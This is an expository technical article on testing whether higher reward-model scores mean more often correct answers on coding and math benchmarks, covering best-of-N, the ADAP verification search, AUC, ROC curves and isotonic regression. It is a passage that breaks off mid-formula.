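# Whether higher reward-model scores mean more correct answers, and how to test it on coding and math benchmarks

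## Reward models, verifiers and the assumption that links them

A reward model is a trained model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, called the score. Developers of language models use the score in place of slower or more expensive judgements, such as whether a person would like the answer or whether it is correct. In coding and mathematics, a slower check called a verifier can usually determine whether an answer is correct, by running the program against tests or comparing the final answer with a known solution. Many methods assume that a higher score never goes with a lower chance of being correct, and researchers can test this assumption where they have both a reward model and a verifier.

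Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, list the main uses of reward models as selection and search at answering time, filtering of synthetic data, and reinforcement learning. All three favour higher-scored answers over lower-scored ones. If the scores misorder answers, especially near the top, these methods will favour worse answers over better ones.

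### How developers train reward models

The commonest recipe starts from preferences. For each prompt, a person or an automatic rule marks one of two answers as the better one. Developers then fit the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired contests, which Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, describe as the canonical choice. If the two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, the formula gives

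P(first answer preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded preferences. For example, a response that scores 2 points higher than another has a predicted 88% chance of being preferred. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to both leaves the probability unchanged, and a single score has no meaning on its own.

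The preferences used to train a reward model can be based on correctness rather than taste. *CodeScaler* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains a coding reward model on programs that a language model wrote during reinforcement learning. It marks programs that passed every test as better than programs that failed any, and adds programs written for other problems as further bad examples.

A second method uses final-answer labels instead of pairs. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) sampled 100 solutions to each of several thousand grade-school problems and labelled each solution by whether it reached the right final answer. They then trained a model to output the probability that a solution is correct. Researchers call this an outcome reward model. Its labels are easy to produce, but a solution that reaches the right number through bad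 reasoning also gets a positive label.

Step labels address that weakness. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) paid people to label each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral, and gathered 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. A model trained on these labels is called a process reward model. It gives each step a probability of being correct, and Lightman and colleagues multiplied these probabilities to score the whole solution. Picking the top-scored solution from many samples solved 78.2% of a representative set of problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition-style questions, while picking with their outcome reward model did clearly worse.

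Human step labels are expensive, so later developers automated them. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, had a language model finish each partial solution eight times and counted the latest step as correct if any attempt reached the known answer. This label measures whether the solution can still reach the right answer, which can happen even after a wrong step. They therefore kept only the solutions where a second language model, acting as judge, located the error in the same place. This left about 40% of the data. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B was trained on data filtered this way.

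A process reward model scores each step of a solution, so developers have to combine those scores into one. They use the product, the minimum or the last step's score, and the choice can change how answers rank. For example, a solution with step scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9 ranks above one with 0.5, 0.95 and 0.95 by the product (0.73 against 0.45) but below it by the last step's score. Zhang and colleagues found that the last step's score worked best for models trained on automatic completions, while the product and the minimum worked better for models trained on human or judge labels. Any claim about how a process reward model ranks answers is therefore specific to the method used to combine the step scores.

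### Verifiers and best-of-N

A verifier takes a prompt and an answer and returns 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci, 2026) uses two typical verifiers. The coding verifier runs a program against a hidden test suite and accepts it only if every test passes. The math verifier compares the final answer with the published one as strings. Some papers, beginning with Cobbe and colleagues, also use "verifier" for the trained model.

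Below, "correct" means accepted by the verifier, and verifiers have flaws. Answer matching accepts a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning, while a good process reward model may give it a low score. Zhang and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B identified the faulty step in 68.1% of 94 such solutions to MATH problems. The resulting low scores are accurate assessments of the reasoning, but they count against the reward model when the test is answer matching.

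The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N. A language model, called the generator, writes N answers to a prompt, and the answer that the reward model scores highest is returned. The answers and their scores form the candidate pool. A pool used for testing also includes the verifier's label for each answer. The generator's pass rate on a prompt is the share of its answers that are correct, which is also the chance that a randomly picked answer is correct. Best-of-N is worth the extra compute only if it succeeds more often than random picking, and it always fails when the pool contains no correct answer.

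Zhu and colleagues tested CodeScaler on HumanEval-X, a benchmark that poses the same coding tasks in several programming languages. In Python, a single program from Qwen3-8B was correct 30.7% of the time. Sampling eight programs per problem and keeping the one that CodeScaler scored highest raised this to 34.8%. The same method raised accuracy from 26.8% to 34.8% in Java, but only from 24.4% to 25.6% in JavaScript.

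Zhang and colleagues sampled eight solutions to each MATH problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and ranked them with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The top-scored solution was correct on 88.0% of problems. The most common final answer among the eight, which can be found without a reward model, was correct on 87.1%. At least one of the eight solutions was correct on 92.0% of problems, so on about 4% of problems the reward model scored a wrong solution above every correct one.

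Cobbe and colleagues found that accuracy rose as they sampled more solutions per problem, up to about 400, and then declined. They suspected that sampling enough solutions turns up wrong ones that the reward model scores highly.

### The success function and the assumption

Fix one prompt, one generator and one reward model. The success function h gives, for each score r, the probability that an answer with that score is correct:

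h(r) = P(correct | score = r).

h(r) is a probability because many different answers can receive the same score r, even though each one is either right or wrong. It is the share of those answers that the verifier would accept. This share depends on the generator as well as the reward model, because a different generator, or the same one at a different sampling temperature, produces a different mix of answers at each score.

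The assumption is that h never falls as the score rises, so r₁ ≤ r₂ implies h(r₁) ≤ h(r₂). Scores with this property are called monotone. Dughmi and colleagues state the assumption in this form as the condition for their adaptive search method's cost guarantee.

A hypothetical example shows how strong the assumption is. Suppose a generator has a 40% pass rate on a prompt and its answers are split equally among five score bands. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in each band for four imaginary reward models.

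| Reward model | Lowest band | Second | Third | Fourth | Highest band | Monotone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | Yes |
| Ordinary | 10 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 70 | Yes |
| Perfect ranking | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | Yes |
| Bad at the top | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 40 | No |

The uninformative model satisfies the assumption because its success function is flat and so never falls. The assumption therefore allows scores that are useless for picking out correct answers. It excludes only misleading scores, where the chance of a correct answer falls as the score rises.

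Perfect ranking is a far stronger condition because it requires every correct answer to outscore every incorrect one. With the ordinary model, 30% of the answers in the top band are wrong and 10% of those in the bottom band are right, so many incorrect answers outscore correct ones. The assumption still holds because it concerns the chance of being correct at each score, not the order of any single pair. Real reward models are far from perfect ranking. In the training records that Zhu and colleagues examined, the top-scored program in a group was correct 79.8% of the time.

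Positive correlation, however, is too weak. Scores from the model that is bad at the top correlate positively with correctness because the pass rate rises across most of the score bands. Best-of-N with three candidates would succeed about 50% of the time, compared with 40% for a random pick. With eight candidates the figure drops to about 45%, and with very many it returns to 40%, because the winner then nearly always comes from the top band. A correlation averages over all the answers, so it can easily be positive despite a fault in the highest-scoring fifth.

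### Calibration and rescaling

A score is calibrated if it equals the chance that the answer is correct, so that 80% of answers with a score of 0.8 are right. Cobbe and colleagues trained a model whose output is meant to be this probability, but CodeScaler's scores are not probabilities. They average 10.94 for correct programs and 3.77 for incorrect ones, so when Zhu and colleagues call its signals "well-calibrated", they can only mean that the two groups are well separated.

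Scores can be monotone without being calibrated. If only 30% of the answers scored 0.8 are correct, the score is badly misleading as a probability, but the assumption holds as long as answers scored 0.9 are correct at least as often. Calibration within a single prompt implies monotone scores, because h(r) then equals r, but calibration over a whole benchmark does not. For example, a benchmark might have two prompts that contribute equal numbers of answers at the scores 0.4 and 0.6. On the first prompt, 80% of the answers scored 0.4 are correct, against 70% of those scored 0.6. On the second, the shares are 0% and 50%. Across both prompts, the shares are 40% and 60%, so the scores are perfectly calibrated over the benchmark, but on the first prompt the answers with the higher score are correct less often.

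The assumption also doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. If every score r for a prompt is replaced with g(r), where g is any strictly increasing function, the answers stay in the same order, ties remain ties, and the success function has the same value at g(r) as it had at r. For example, when Zhu and colleagues train a generator with CodeScaler, they pass the raw score z of a valid program through ln(1 + e^z) to make it positive. This turns −2 into about 0.13 and 3.77 into about 3.79 without changing the order of the programs. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the success rate of best-of-N also depends on the scores only through their ranks within the prompt. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) build a training objective on the same idea, which they call order consistency. They argue that a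 reward model used to pick out good answers need only match the true reward up to an increasing transformation.

If scores are monotone but badly calibrated, a developer can correct them afterwards with a suitable increasing curve. This doesn't work if the success function falls as scores rise, because the scores are in the wrong order and an increasing curve preserves that order.

### Comparing answers within a prompt and across prompts

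The assumption is about within-prompt comparisons, which compare two answers to the same prompt. Much published evidence instead uses pooled comparisons, in which the two answers may come from different prompts.

The two can differ because a reward model may score all the answers to one prompt higher than all the answers to another. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, point out that adding a constant to every score for one prompt doesn't change within-prompt comparisons or best-of-N choices, but does change which answers survive when a whole dataset is filtered by score. Bradley–Terry training does not determine that constant. In their main experiment, they subtracted from each score the average score of other, separately sampled answers to the same prompt, then kept the top 30% of all answers. This left every within-prompt ranking unchanged, but the average helpfulness of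 the kept answers fell for all six of the main reward models they tested, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

The usual summary of such comparisons is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". Within-prompt AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect answer to the same prompt, counting a tie as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Pooled AUC drops the requirement that both answers belong to the same prompt. Neither version is affected by applying one strictly increasing function to all the scores, or by how common correct answers are, which is partly why *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) prefers AUC to plain accuracy.

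Pooled AUC mostly measures differences between prompts. With 100 prompts and five correct and five incorrect answers to each, only 2,500 of the 250,000 correct–incorrect pairs share a prompt. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) examines scores based on a language model's confidence in the words it writes, and reports that pairs from different prompts made up 99.05% of the total on average. One such score, the logit gap, had a pooled AUC of 0.799 but ordered pairs from the same prompt correctly only 58.3% of the time. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) describes the extreme case, a score that depends only on the prompt. Its within-prompt AUC is exactly 0.5 because all answers to a prompt tie, but its pooled AUC can be high just because easy prompts get more correct answers.

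This caution applies to CodeScaler's reported AUC of 0.879, because Zhu and colleagues describe the pairs behind it as randomly sampled and do not say that both programs in a pair answer the same problem. Even a within-prompt AUC cannot establish that higher scores mean more correct answers. It is at least 0.5 when scores are monotone, but it also reaches about 0.67 for the imaginary model that is bad at the top of its score range.

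## What a search procedure gains from the assumption

Dughmi and colleagues rely on monotone scores for a search method called ADAP. Unlike best-of-N, ADAP runs the verifier on the most promising answers, one at a time, and returns the first one that passes. Each check takes time or money, so the goal is to find a correct answer using as little of either as possible. The scores determine which answers ADAP checks first, and that order is good only if the assumption holds.

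### The cost model

The search can do two things. It can generate an answer and score it, at a combined cost of c_rew, or it can verify an answer that it has already scored, at a cost of c_ver. If it generates N_rew answers and verifies N_ver of them before one passes, the total cost is

J = c_rew·N_rew + c_ver·N_ver.

The model covers only prompts that the generator has some chance of solving, because a search that never finds a correct answer would take infinite effort. The search can use only the answers' scores and the results of earlier checks, not the content of the answers. In math, it may therefore be worth checking a final answer that the verifier has already rejected in another solution.

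In the main experiments, checking an answer costs ten times as much as generating and scoring it. This ratio is plausible for coding. Dughmi and colleagues estimate that testing one program took 20 to 30 seconds of CPU time, and their totals imply that generating and scoring one took about one second of GPU time. The true cost ratio depends on the relative prices of CPU and GPU time. Zhu and colleagues report that choosing programs with CodeScaler is about ten times faster than choosing them with unit tests, but their comparison leaves out the cost of generating the programs, which c_rew includes. In math, matching answers takes almost no compute, so the ratio of 10 represents other settings where checking is expensive.

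### The best rule when the success function is known

Suppose first that the success function h and the frequency of each score are known. Let J* be the lowest expected cost that any search can achieve from a fresh start. When the search generates an answer with score r, it can discard the answer or verify it. Discarding it leaves an expected cost of J*. Verifying it adds a cost of c_ver, and leaves an expected cost of J* only if the answer fails, which happens with probability 1 − h(r). Verifying therefore has the lower expected cost when h(r)·J* is greater than c_ver, which means h(r) exceeds the threshold τ* = c_ver/J*.

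The threshold has to balance the cost of generating one more answer against the expected benefit of having it. This gives the equation

c_ver·E[max(h(R) − τ*, 0)] = τ*·c_rew,

where R is the score of a randomly generated answer and E is the average over such answers. As τ* rises, the left side never rises and the right side always does, so there is exactly one solution. The lowest expected cost is then c_ver/τ*. Dughmi and colleagues also prove that saving answers for later brings no benefit. After a failed check the search is back where it started, so an answer that was not worth checking before is still not worth checking.

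The "ordinary" reward model from the earlier example shows how this works. Its five equally common score bands contain 10%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 70% correct answers. With c_rew = 1 and c_ver = 10, suppose that only the top two bands are above the threshold. The equation becomes

10 × 0.2 × [(0.7 − τ*) + (0.5 − τ*)] = τ*,

which gives τ* = 0.48. This lies between 40% and 50%, so the supposition was right. The best search verifies answers from the top two bands, discards the rest and pays 10/0.48, or about 20.8, on average. A search that verifies every answer as it arrives pays 11 per answer and succeeds 40% of the time, so its average cost is 27.5.

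The equation has the same form as one that the economist Martin Weitzman derived for the Pandora's box problem, in which a person pays to open boxes containing random prizes and must decide when to stop. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, applied Weitzman's rule to language models by treating each generated answer as a box and its score as the prize. Their method matched best-of-N's performance with 15–35% fewer generations. Because the score itself was the prize, this result doesn't depend on whether higher-scored answers are more often correct. That does matter in ADAP, where the prize is an answer that passes the verifier.

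### How ADAP searches without knowing it

In practice nobody knows h or the distribution of scores for a new prompt. ADAP copes by working in rounds of increasing size. Each round has four steps:

1. Generate a batch of new answers and score them.
2. Add them to the pool of answers that the verifier has not yet checked.
3. Rank the whole pool by score.
4. Verify from the top down until an answer passes or the round's allowance of checks runs out.

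Rejected answers leave the pool, and unchecked ones stay for the next round. If one check takes as much compute as generating 10 answers, the published formulas give 8 answers and up to 6 checks in the first round, 32 answers and 12 checks in the second, and 64 and 24 in the third, with both numbers doubling each round after that. An easy prompt usually ends in the first round, which takes no more compute than generating 68 answers, so the larger rounds are usually needed only for hard prompts.

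ADAP relies on monotonicity when it ranks answers. If h never falls as the score rises, the highest-scored unchecked answer is at least as likely to pass as any other in the pool, so it is always the best one to check next, and ADAP doesn't need to estimate h. The assumption also makes it safe to keep old answers in the pool, because although a high-scoring old answer may take a check that would otherwise go to a new one, the new one was no more likely to be correct.

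The table applies ADAP to all four imaginary reward models from the earlier example. The costs for ADAP are approximate.

| Reward model | Lowest possible cost, with h known | Verifying every answer | ADAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | 27.5 | 27.5 | 34 |
| Ordinary | 20.8 | 27.5 | 25 |
| Perfect ranking | 12.5 | 27.5 | 20 |
| Bad at the top | 20.8 | 27.5 | 30 |

The model that is bad at the top has the same five success rates as the ordinary one, in a different order. A search given h would skip the top band, so the minimum compute is the same for both models. ADAP starts with the top band, where only 40% of answers are correct, and uses more compute than a search that ignores the scores. It also uses more compute than that search when the scores are uninformative, because it generates eight answers before it checks any.

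### The guarantee

Dughmi and colleagues prove that on any prompt with monotone scores, ADAP's expected cost is at most 154 times the lowest possible cost, regardless of the generator, the level of difficulty or the cost ratio.

The proof starts from the fact that with monotone scores, the best rule is a cut-off on the score itself. If h exceeds τ* at one score, it also does so at every higher score. Let q be the share of answers above a given cut-off, and let s be the share that are both above it and correct. A search that verifies only answers above the cut-off generates 1/s answers and verifies q/s of them on average, so its expected cost is

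(c_rew + c_ver·q)/s.

ADAP is not given q or s, but its rounds keep growing, so eventually one is large enough. That round generates at least 2/s answers and allows enough checks to cover the ones likely to fall above the cut-off. It fails at most about 16% of the time, and the next round fails at most about 2% of the time. The compute limit doubles each round, but the chance of needing another round shrinks much faster, so the expected compute for the later rounds stays within a fixed multiple of the optimum. The earlier, smaller rounds add a similar amount. These amounts, together with the losses from rounding q and s to powers of two, give the factor of 154.

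This guarantee is loose. Verifying every answer costs (c_rew + c_ver)/p on average when the pass rate is p. Any search must generate 1/p answers on average before a correct one appears, so it costs at least c_rew/p. Verifying everything therefore costs at most 1 + c_ver/c_rew times as much as the best search, whatever the scores. At a cost ratio of 10, that factor is 11. ADAP's guarantee is better only when checking an answer costs more than 153 times as much as generating and scoring it. At lower ratios, the case for ADAP rests on its experimental results. Dughmi and colleagues leave open what the best possible factor is under monotonicity.

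### Why the search needs some assumption

The theorem shows how much monotonicity helps when c_ver is much larger than c_rew. Without any assumption about how scores relate to correctness, every search method has a worst-case factor that grows in proportion to c_ver/c_rew.

The argument uses a simple bad case in which m different scores are equally common, answers with one particular score are always correct, and all others are wrong. If a search procedure is given the right score, it can draw answers until that score appears and verify once, at an expected cost of c_rew·m + c_ver. Without that information, it has to try the scores one after another, which takes at least (m + 1)/2 checks on average. With m = 1,000, c_rew = 1 and c_ver = 1,000, the expected cost is 2,000 with the information and at least 500,500 without it, about 250 times as much.

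How large m can be depends on which success functions the search has to allow for. Dughmi and colleagues measure this with a version of the star number. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2014) introduced the star number for the problem of learning a classifier from as few labels as possible. Given a set of possible classifiers, with one chosen as the centre, the star number is the largest number of points such that, for each one, the set contains a classifier that disagrees with the centre at that point and at none of the others. The star number is 2 for classifiers that output "yes" above some cut-off and "no" below it, and infinite for classifiers that output "yes" inside some interval and "no" outside it.

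Searching for one correct answer is a simpler task than learning a classifier, so Dughmi and colleagues fix the centre as the function that marks every answer incorrect. The centred star number then counts how many scores could each be the only one with correct answers. They prove that for any search method there is a case where it pays at least

¼ × min(centred star number, c_ver/c_rew)

times the lowest possible cost. They also describe a method that stays within 6 times the same minimum when checks cost at least as much as generation, so the bound is right up to a constant.

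For cut-offs the centred star number is 1. If answers with one score are correct, answers with any higher score must be too, so two scores can't each be the only correct one. The lower bound therefore doesn't rule out a constant-factor guarantee for monotone scores. For intervals the number is infinite, because the correct answers could lie in any narrow band of scores. Even a small relaxation of the assumption, allowing h to rise and then fall, therefore rules out any constant-factor guarantee. A reward model has a success function of this kind if its answers become less likely to be correct at the highest scores. But the bound concerns the worst case, and a mild dip in h may do little harm, as the table of imaginary models shows.

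### What ADAP saved in experiments

Dughmi and colleagues tested ADAP on problems from HMMT, a mathematics competition for secondary-school students, and LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming problems. They kept the 27 math problems and 83 coding problems for which at least one of 512 generated answers was correct, and ran every search on ten random orderings of the answers.

The main baseline, DAP₁, generates the same number of answers for every problem and verifies the same number of the highest-scored ones. These two numbers are its budget. For each ordering, an oracle with access to the correct answers picks the budget that solves every problem with the least compute. A stricter version, called robust, must use one budget that works on all ten orderings. DAP₁₀ sorts the problems by pass rate into ten groups and gives each group its own budget. SampleAware picks the successful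 budget that uses the least compute separately for each problem and ordering, so no real search could use less.

| Policy | HMMT: mean cost | Relative to ADAP | LiveCodeBench: mean cost | Relative to ADAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SampleAware | 602 | 0.33 | 180 | 0.24 |
| DAP₁₀ | 934 | 0.51 | 473 | 0.63 |
| ADAP | 1,819 | 1.00 | 748 | 1.00 |
| DAP₁ | 4,597 | 2.53 | 3,788 | 5.07 |
| DAP₁, robust | 5,330 | 2.93 | 4,102 | 5.49 |

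DAP₁ used 2.5 times as much compute as ADAP in math and 5.1 times as much in coding. The larger figures of 2.9 and 5.5 in Dughmi and colleagues' introduction match the robust version. ADAP used about three to four times as much compute as SampleAware, which is far better than a factor of 154 would suggest. A fixed-budget search with the same average compute as ADAP solved only 74% of the math trials and 88% of the coding trials, while ADAP solved them all.

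ADAP kept its advantage over DAP₁ at other ratios of checking cost to generation cost. In coding, the advantage grew from 3.3 times when checking an answer cost as much as generating one to 6.7 times when checking cost 30 times as much. In math, it stayed between 2.5 and 2.7 times. With two other generators on the math problems, DAP₁ cost 2.8 and 2.9 times as much as ADAP.

These comparisons don't show how much the reward-model scores help, because none of the baselines separates the benefit of ranking from the benefit of stopping early. DAP₁ uses its whole budget on every problem, even if the first check succeeds, and the hardest problem determines the size of that budget. On LiveCodeBench, the robust version generates 512 programs and tests 359 of them for every problem. ADAP stops at the first correct answer, which would save a lot of compute even with random scores. The math results support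 this, since the reward model there ranked correct answers above incorrect ones only slightly more often than chance, yet ADAP still used much less compute than DAP₁. Running ADAP with shuffled scores would separate the two benefits.

DAP₁₀ used less compute than ADAP on both benchmarks. It relies on pass rates that a developer wouldn't know in advance, but the result suggests that a good estimate of a problem's difficulty could be as useful as a clever search.

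### What happens when the assumption fails

The theorem requires h to be monotone on each prompt, not just on average across a benchmark. If the assumption fails on one prompt, ADAP's guarantee is lost only for that prompt.

Such a failure raises the cost of the search, but ADAP still returns only answers that the verifier has accepted, so any wrong answer it returns is one the verifier wrongly accepted. The extra cost can be very large. At a cost ratio of 10, every round after the first allows only three checks for every eight new answers, so the lowest-scored answers may never be checked. If only the lowest-scored fifth of the answers contained correct ones, ADAP would most likely search forever, and its expected cost would be infinite, while verifying every answer would still succeed at a cost of 11/p. A developer would set a spending limit, and the search would then end without an answer.

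Misleading scores are more dangerous in systems that sometimes skip the verifier. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) studies policies with two thresholds. The system accepts answers that score above the upper threshold, rejects those below the lower one and sends only the answers in between to a more resource-intensive verifier. A wrong answer with a high enough score can therefore reach the user unchecked. The paper's algorithm limits this risk by checking a small random sample of the accepted and rejected answers and moving the thresholds when it finds mistakes. This keeps the share of wrong answers that it accepts close to a chosen nonzero target, even if the scores are poor. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026) extends the method to a choice of several scorers. There, when a random check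 finds that an accepted answer is wrong, the system adjusts its threshold for later answers but still lets that one through.

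## What monotone scores imply for one prompt, and why AUC is not enough

Within-prompt AUC can refute, but not confirm, the assumption that Dughmi and colleagues make about each prompt. It is the obvious check to run because it takes little work and doesn't require estimating h.

### The likelihood ratio

Take one prompt with a pass rate p strictly between 0 and 1. Let f₁(r) be the density of the score r among correct answers and f₀(r) its density among incorrect ones. If the reward model gives only a few distinct scores, these are simply the shares of each group with the score r. Correct answers with that score make up p·f₁(r) of the total, and incorrect ones make up (1 − p)·f₀(r), so

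h(r) = p·f₁(r) / (p·f₁(r) + (1 − p)·f₀(r)).

The odds of being correct have a simpler form:

h(r) / (1 − h(r)) = p/(1 − p) × f₁(r)/f₀(r).

The last factor, f₁/f₀, is the likelihood ratio. The pass rate only multiplies this ratio by a constant, and h increases with the odds. So h never decreases as the score rises if and only if the likelihood ratio never decreases.

For example, this can go wrong in a pool of ten correct and ten incorrect answers, where the reward model gives each answer a low, middle or high score.

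| Score | Correct answers | Incorrect answers | Likelihood ratio | Success rate h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 7 | 0.14 | 12.5% |
| Middle | 8 | 1 | 8 | 88.9% |
| High | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 33.3% |

These scores aren't monotone, and changing the pass rate wouldn't make them so. If only 10% of the answers were correct, with the same spread of scores among correct answers and among incorrect ones, the success rates would be 1.6%, 47% and 5%. At a pass rate of 90% they would be 56%, 99% and 82%. The middle score has the highest success rate each time. A tester can therefore balance a pool by randomly discarding some of the incorrect answers without changing whether the underlying scores are monotone. Switching to another generator can change this, because it usually changes f₁ and f₀ as well as the pass rate.

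### The ROC curve

AUC is the area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. For a given cut-off score, T is the share of correct answers that reach it, and F is the share of incorrect answers that do. The ROC curve plots T against F for every possible cut-off. It starts at (0, 0), where the cut-off is too high for any answer to reach, and ends at (1, 1), where every answer reaches it.

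Lowering the cut-off past a score r raises T in proportion to f₁(r) and F in proportion to f₀(r), so the slope of the curve there is the likelihood ratio f₁(r)/f₀(r). *Properties of the Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood ROC Model* (2013) states this for finite data, where each score level adds one straight segment. In the example, the curve runs from (0, 0) through (0.2, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.9) to (1, 1), with slopes of 0.5, 8 and 0.14.

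Scores decrease from left to right along the ROC curve. If the likelihood ratio never falls as scores rise, the slope never increases from left to right, so the curve is concave. Gneiting and Vogel (2018), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves*, prove that a monotone success function, a monotone likelihood ratio and a concave ROC curve are equivalent, for both continuous and discrete scores. The example's curve is not concave because its slope rises from 0.5 to 8. Machine-learning papers often call a concave ROC curve "convex".

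A concave curve that joins (0, 0) to (1, 1) can't go below the diagonal between them. At every cut-off, then, T is at least as large as F, and a correct answer is at least as likely as an incorrect one to reach the cut-off. Statisticians say that the correct answers are stochastically higher. Since the area under the diagonal is 0.5, the AUC must be at least 0.5. The full chain is

monotone h ⇔ monotone likelihood ratio ⇔ concave ROC curve ⇒ correct answers stochastically higher ⇒ AUC ≥ 0.5.

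### Why the chain doesn't run backwards

Correct answers can have stochastically higher scores than incorrect ones even when the success rate does not always rise with the score. The imaginary reward model that is bad at the top is an example. Its top band contains 20% of the correct answers and 20% of the incorrect ones, and its top two bands together contain 55% of the correct answers and 30% of the incorrect ones. T is at least as large as F at every cut-off, but the success rate drops from 70% in the fourth band to 40% in the highest.

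Scores are monotone exactly when the correct answers are stochastically higher than the incorrect ones within every interval of scores, not just over the whole range (Mösching and Dümbgen, 2020, *Estimation of a Likelihood Ratio Ordered Family of Distributions*). The imaginary model's scores have this order overall, but it is reversed within the top two bands, where 36% of the correct answers are in the higher band, compared with 67% of the incorrect ones.

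The three-score example shows that an AUC above 0.5 does not guarantee that the highest-scoring answers are the most likely to be correct. Ten correct and ten incorrect answers form 100 pairs. The correct answer has the higher score in 64 of them, and 17 are ties, so the AUC is (64 + 8.5)/100 = 0.725. Under Gneiting and Vogel's suggested labels, this is "moderate" predictive strength. But an answer with the high score is correct only 33% of the time, compared with 50% for an answer picked at random. The AUC is well above 0.5 mainly because many incorrect answers have low scores. Among answers with middle or high scores, it is 0.22.

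Smooth score distributions can have the same problem. Suppose that correct answers have normally distributed scores with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, while incorrect answers have mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The AUC is Φ(1/√5), or about 0.67, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is

ln 2 − (r − 1)²/2 + r²/8.

Its slope is 1 − 3r/4, which is negative above r = 4/3. With a pass rate of 50%, h peaks at 70% there, then falls to 45% at a score of 3 and 14% at a score of 4. Correct answers have the higher average score, but incorrect answers are more spread out, so they make up most of the answers at both extremes. About 31% of all answers score above 4/3, where h falls as the score rises.

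Gneiting and Vogel note that two normal distributions give a concave ROC curve only if their spreads are equal. If the scores of correct answers are more spread out, monotonicity fails at the bottom of the range, where a very low score is a sign of a correct answer. This does little harm when selecting the highest-scoring answers.

Equal spreads guarantee that h is monotone only for some kinds of distribution. Suppose correct answers have the same score distribution as incorrect ones, shifted upwards. Gui and colleagues prove that h is monotone for every size of shift exactly when the logarithm of the density is concave. Normal and Laplace distributions meet this condition, but Student's t, which produces extreme values more often, does not.

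In practice, a violation matters only if h falls at scores that a search will often reach. If the incorrect answers in the normal example had a standard deviation of 1.1 instead of 2, h would start to fall only at a score of about 5.8, and only about one answer in two million would score higher. The violation would be too rare to detect in any realistic pool or to harm any realistic search.

Therefore, if the AUC on a prompt is below 0.5 by more than sampling error can explain, monotonicity fails on that prompt, but an AUC above 0.5 is not enough to tell whether it holds.

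### Isotonic regression

A more direct approach is to estimate h under the constraint that it never falls, and see how far the data depart from the result. Isotonic regression does this. It finds the non-decreasing curve with the smallest total squared distance from the labels, counting a correct answer as 1 and an incorrect one as 0. The standard algorithm, pool adjacent violators, works through the three-score example as follows:

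1. Treat each score level as a block and compute its success rate. From low to high, the rates are 1/8, 8/9 and 1/3.
2. Compare the low and middle blocks. The rate rises from 0.125 to 0.889, so leave them alone.
3. Compare the middle and high blocks. The rate falls from 0.889 to 0.333, so merge them. The merged block has 9 correct answers out of 12, a rate of 0.75.
4. Compare the merged block with the one below it. The rate rises from 0.125 to 0.75, so stop.

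The fitted success rates are 12.5%, 75% and 75%. With more score levels, a merged block can have a lower rate than the block below it, and the algorithm then merges those two as well.

On the ROC curve, merging the middle and high scores removes the point (0.2, 0.1) and draws a straight line from (0, 0) to (0.3, 0.9). The result is the ROC convex hull, the lowest concave curve that never goes below the original. Its two segments have slopes of 3 and 1/7, which at a pass rate of 50% correspond to success rates of 75% and 12.5%, the same as the fitted values. Fawcett and Niculescu-Mizil (2007), in *PAV and the ROC convex hull*, show that merging scores this way and taking the convex hull are equivalent in general. Berta, Bach and Jordan prove that isotonic regression leaves the hull unchanged.

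Isotonic regression can turn a misleading difference in score into a tie, but it never reverses the order of two answers. In the example, these ties raise the AUC from 0.725 to 0.80, although a fit to 20 answers is bound to look better on those answers than on new ones.

The fitted curve is always monotone, so its shape is no evidence that the scores are monotone. The evidence is the gap between the fitted and observed success rates, but small pools produce gaps by chance. If middle-scored and high-scored answers both had a true success rate of 75%, a sample of three high-scored answers would still contain at most one correct answer about 16% of the time. Gneiting and Vogel observe that ROC curves drawn from real data usually fail to be concave. A test therefore has to measure whether the violations of monotonicity are larger than chance would produce.

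### How the ROC curve determines selection accuracy

*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that for a single prompt, the pass rate and the ROC curve completely determine the accuracy of two common selection methods, best-of-N and a form of rejection sampling. This form of rejection sampling generates answers until one reaches a cut-off score, then returns that answer.

In rejection sampling, an answer passes the cut-off with probability a = p·T + (1 − p)·F, so the method generates 1/a answers on average, and the one it returns is correct with probability p·T/a. In the three-score example, accepting middle and high scores gives T = 0.9 and F = 0.3, so the method generates 1.7 answers on average and is correct 75% of the time. Accepting only high scores raises the average to 6.7 answers and lowers accuracy to 33%. When the ROC curve is concave, raising the cut-off never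 lowers accuracy.

The improvement over a random pick is

p·(1 − p)·(T − F)/a,

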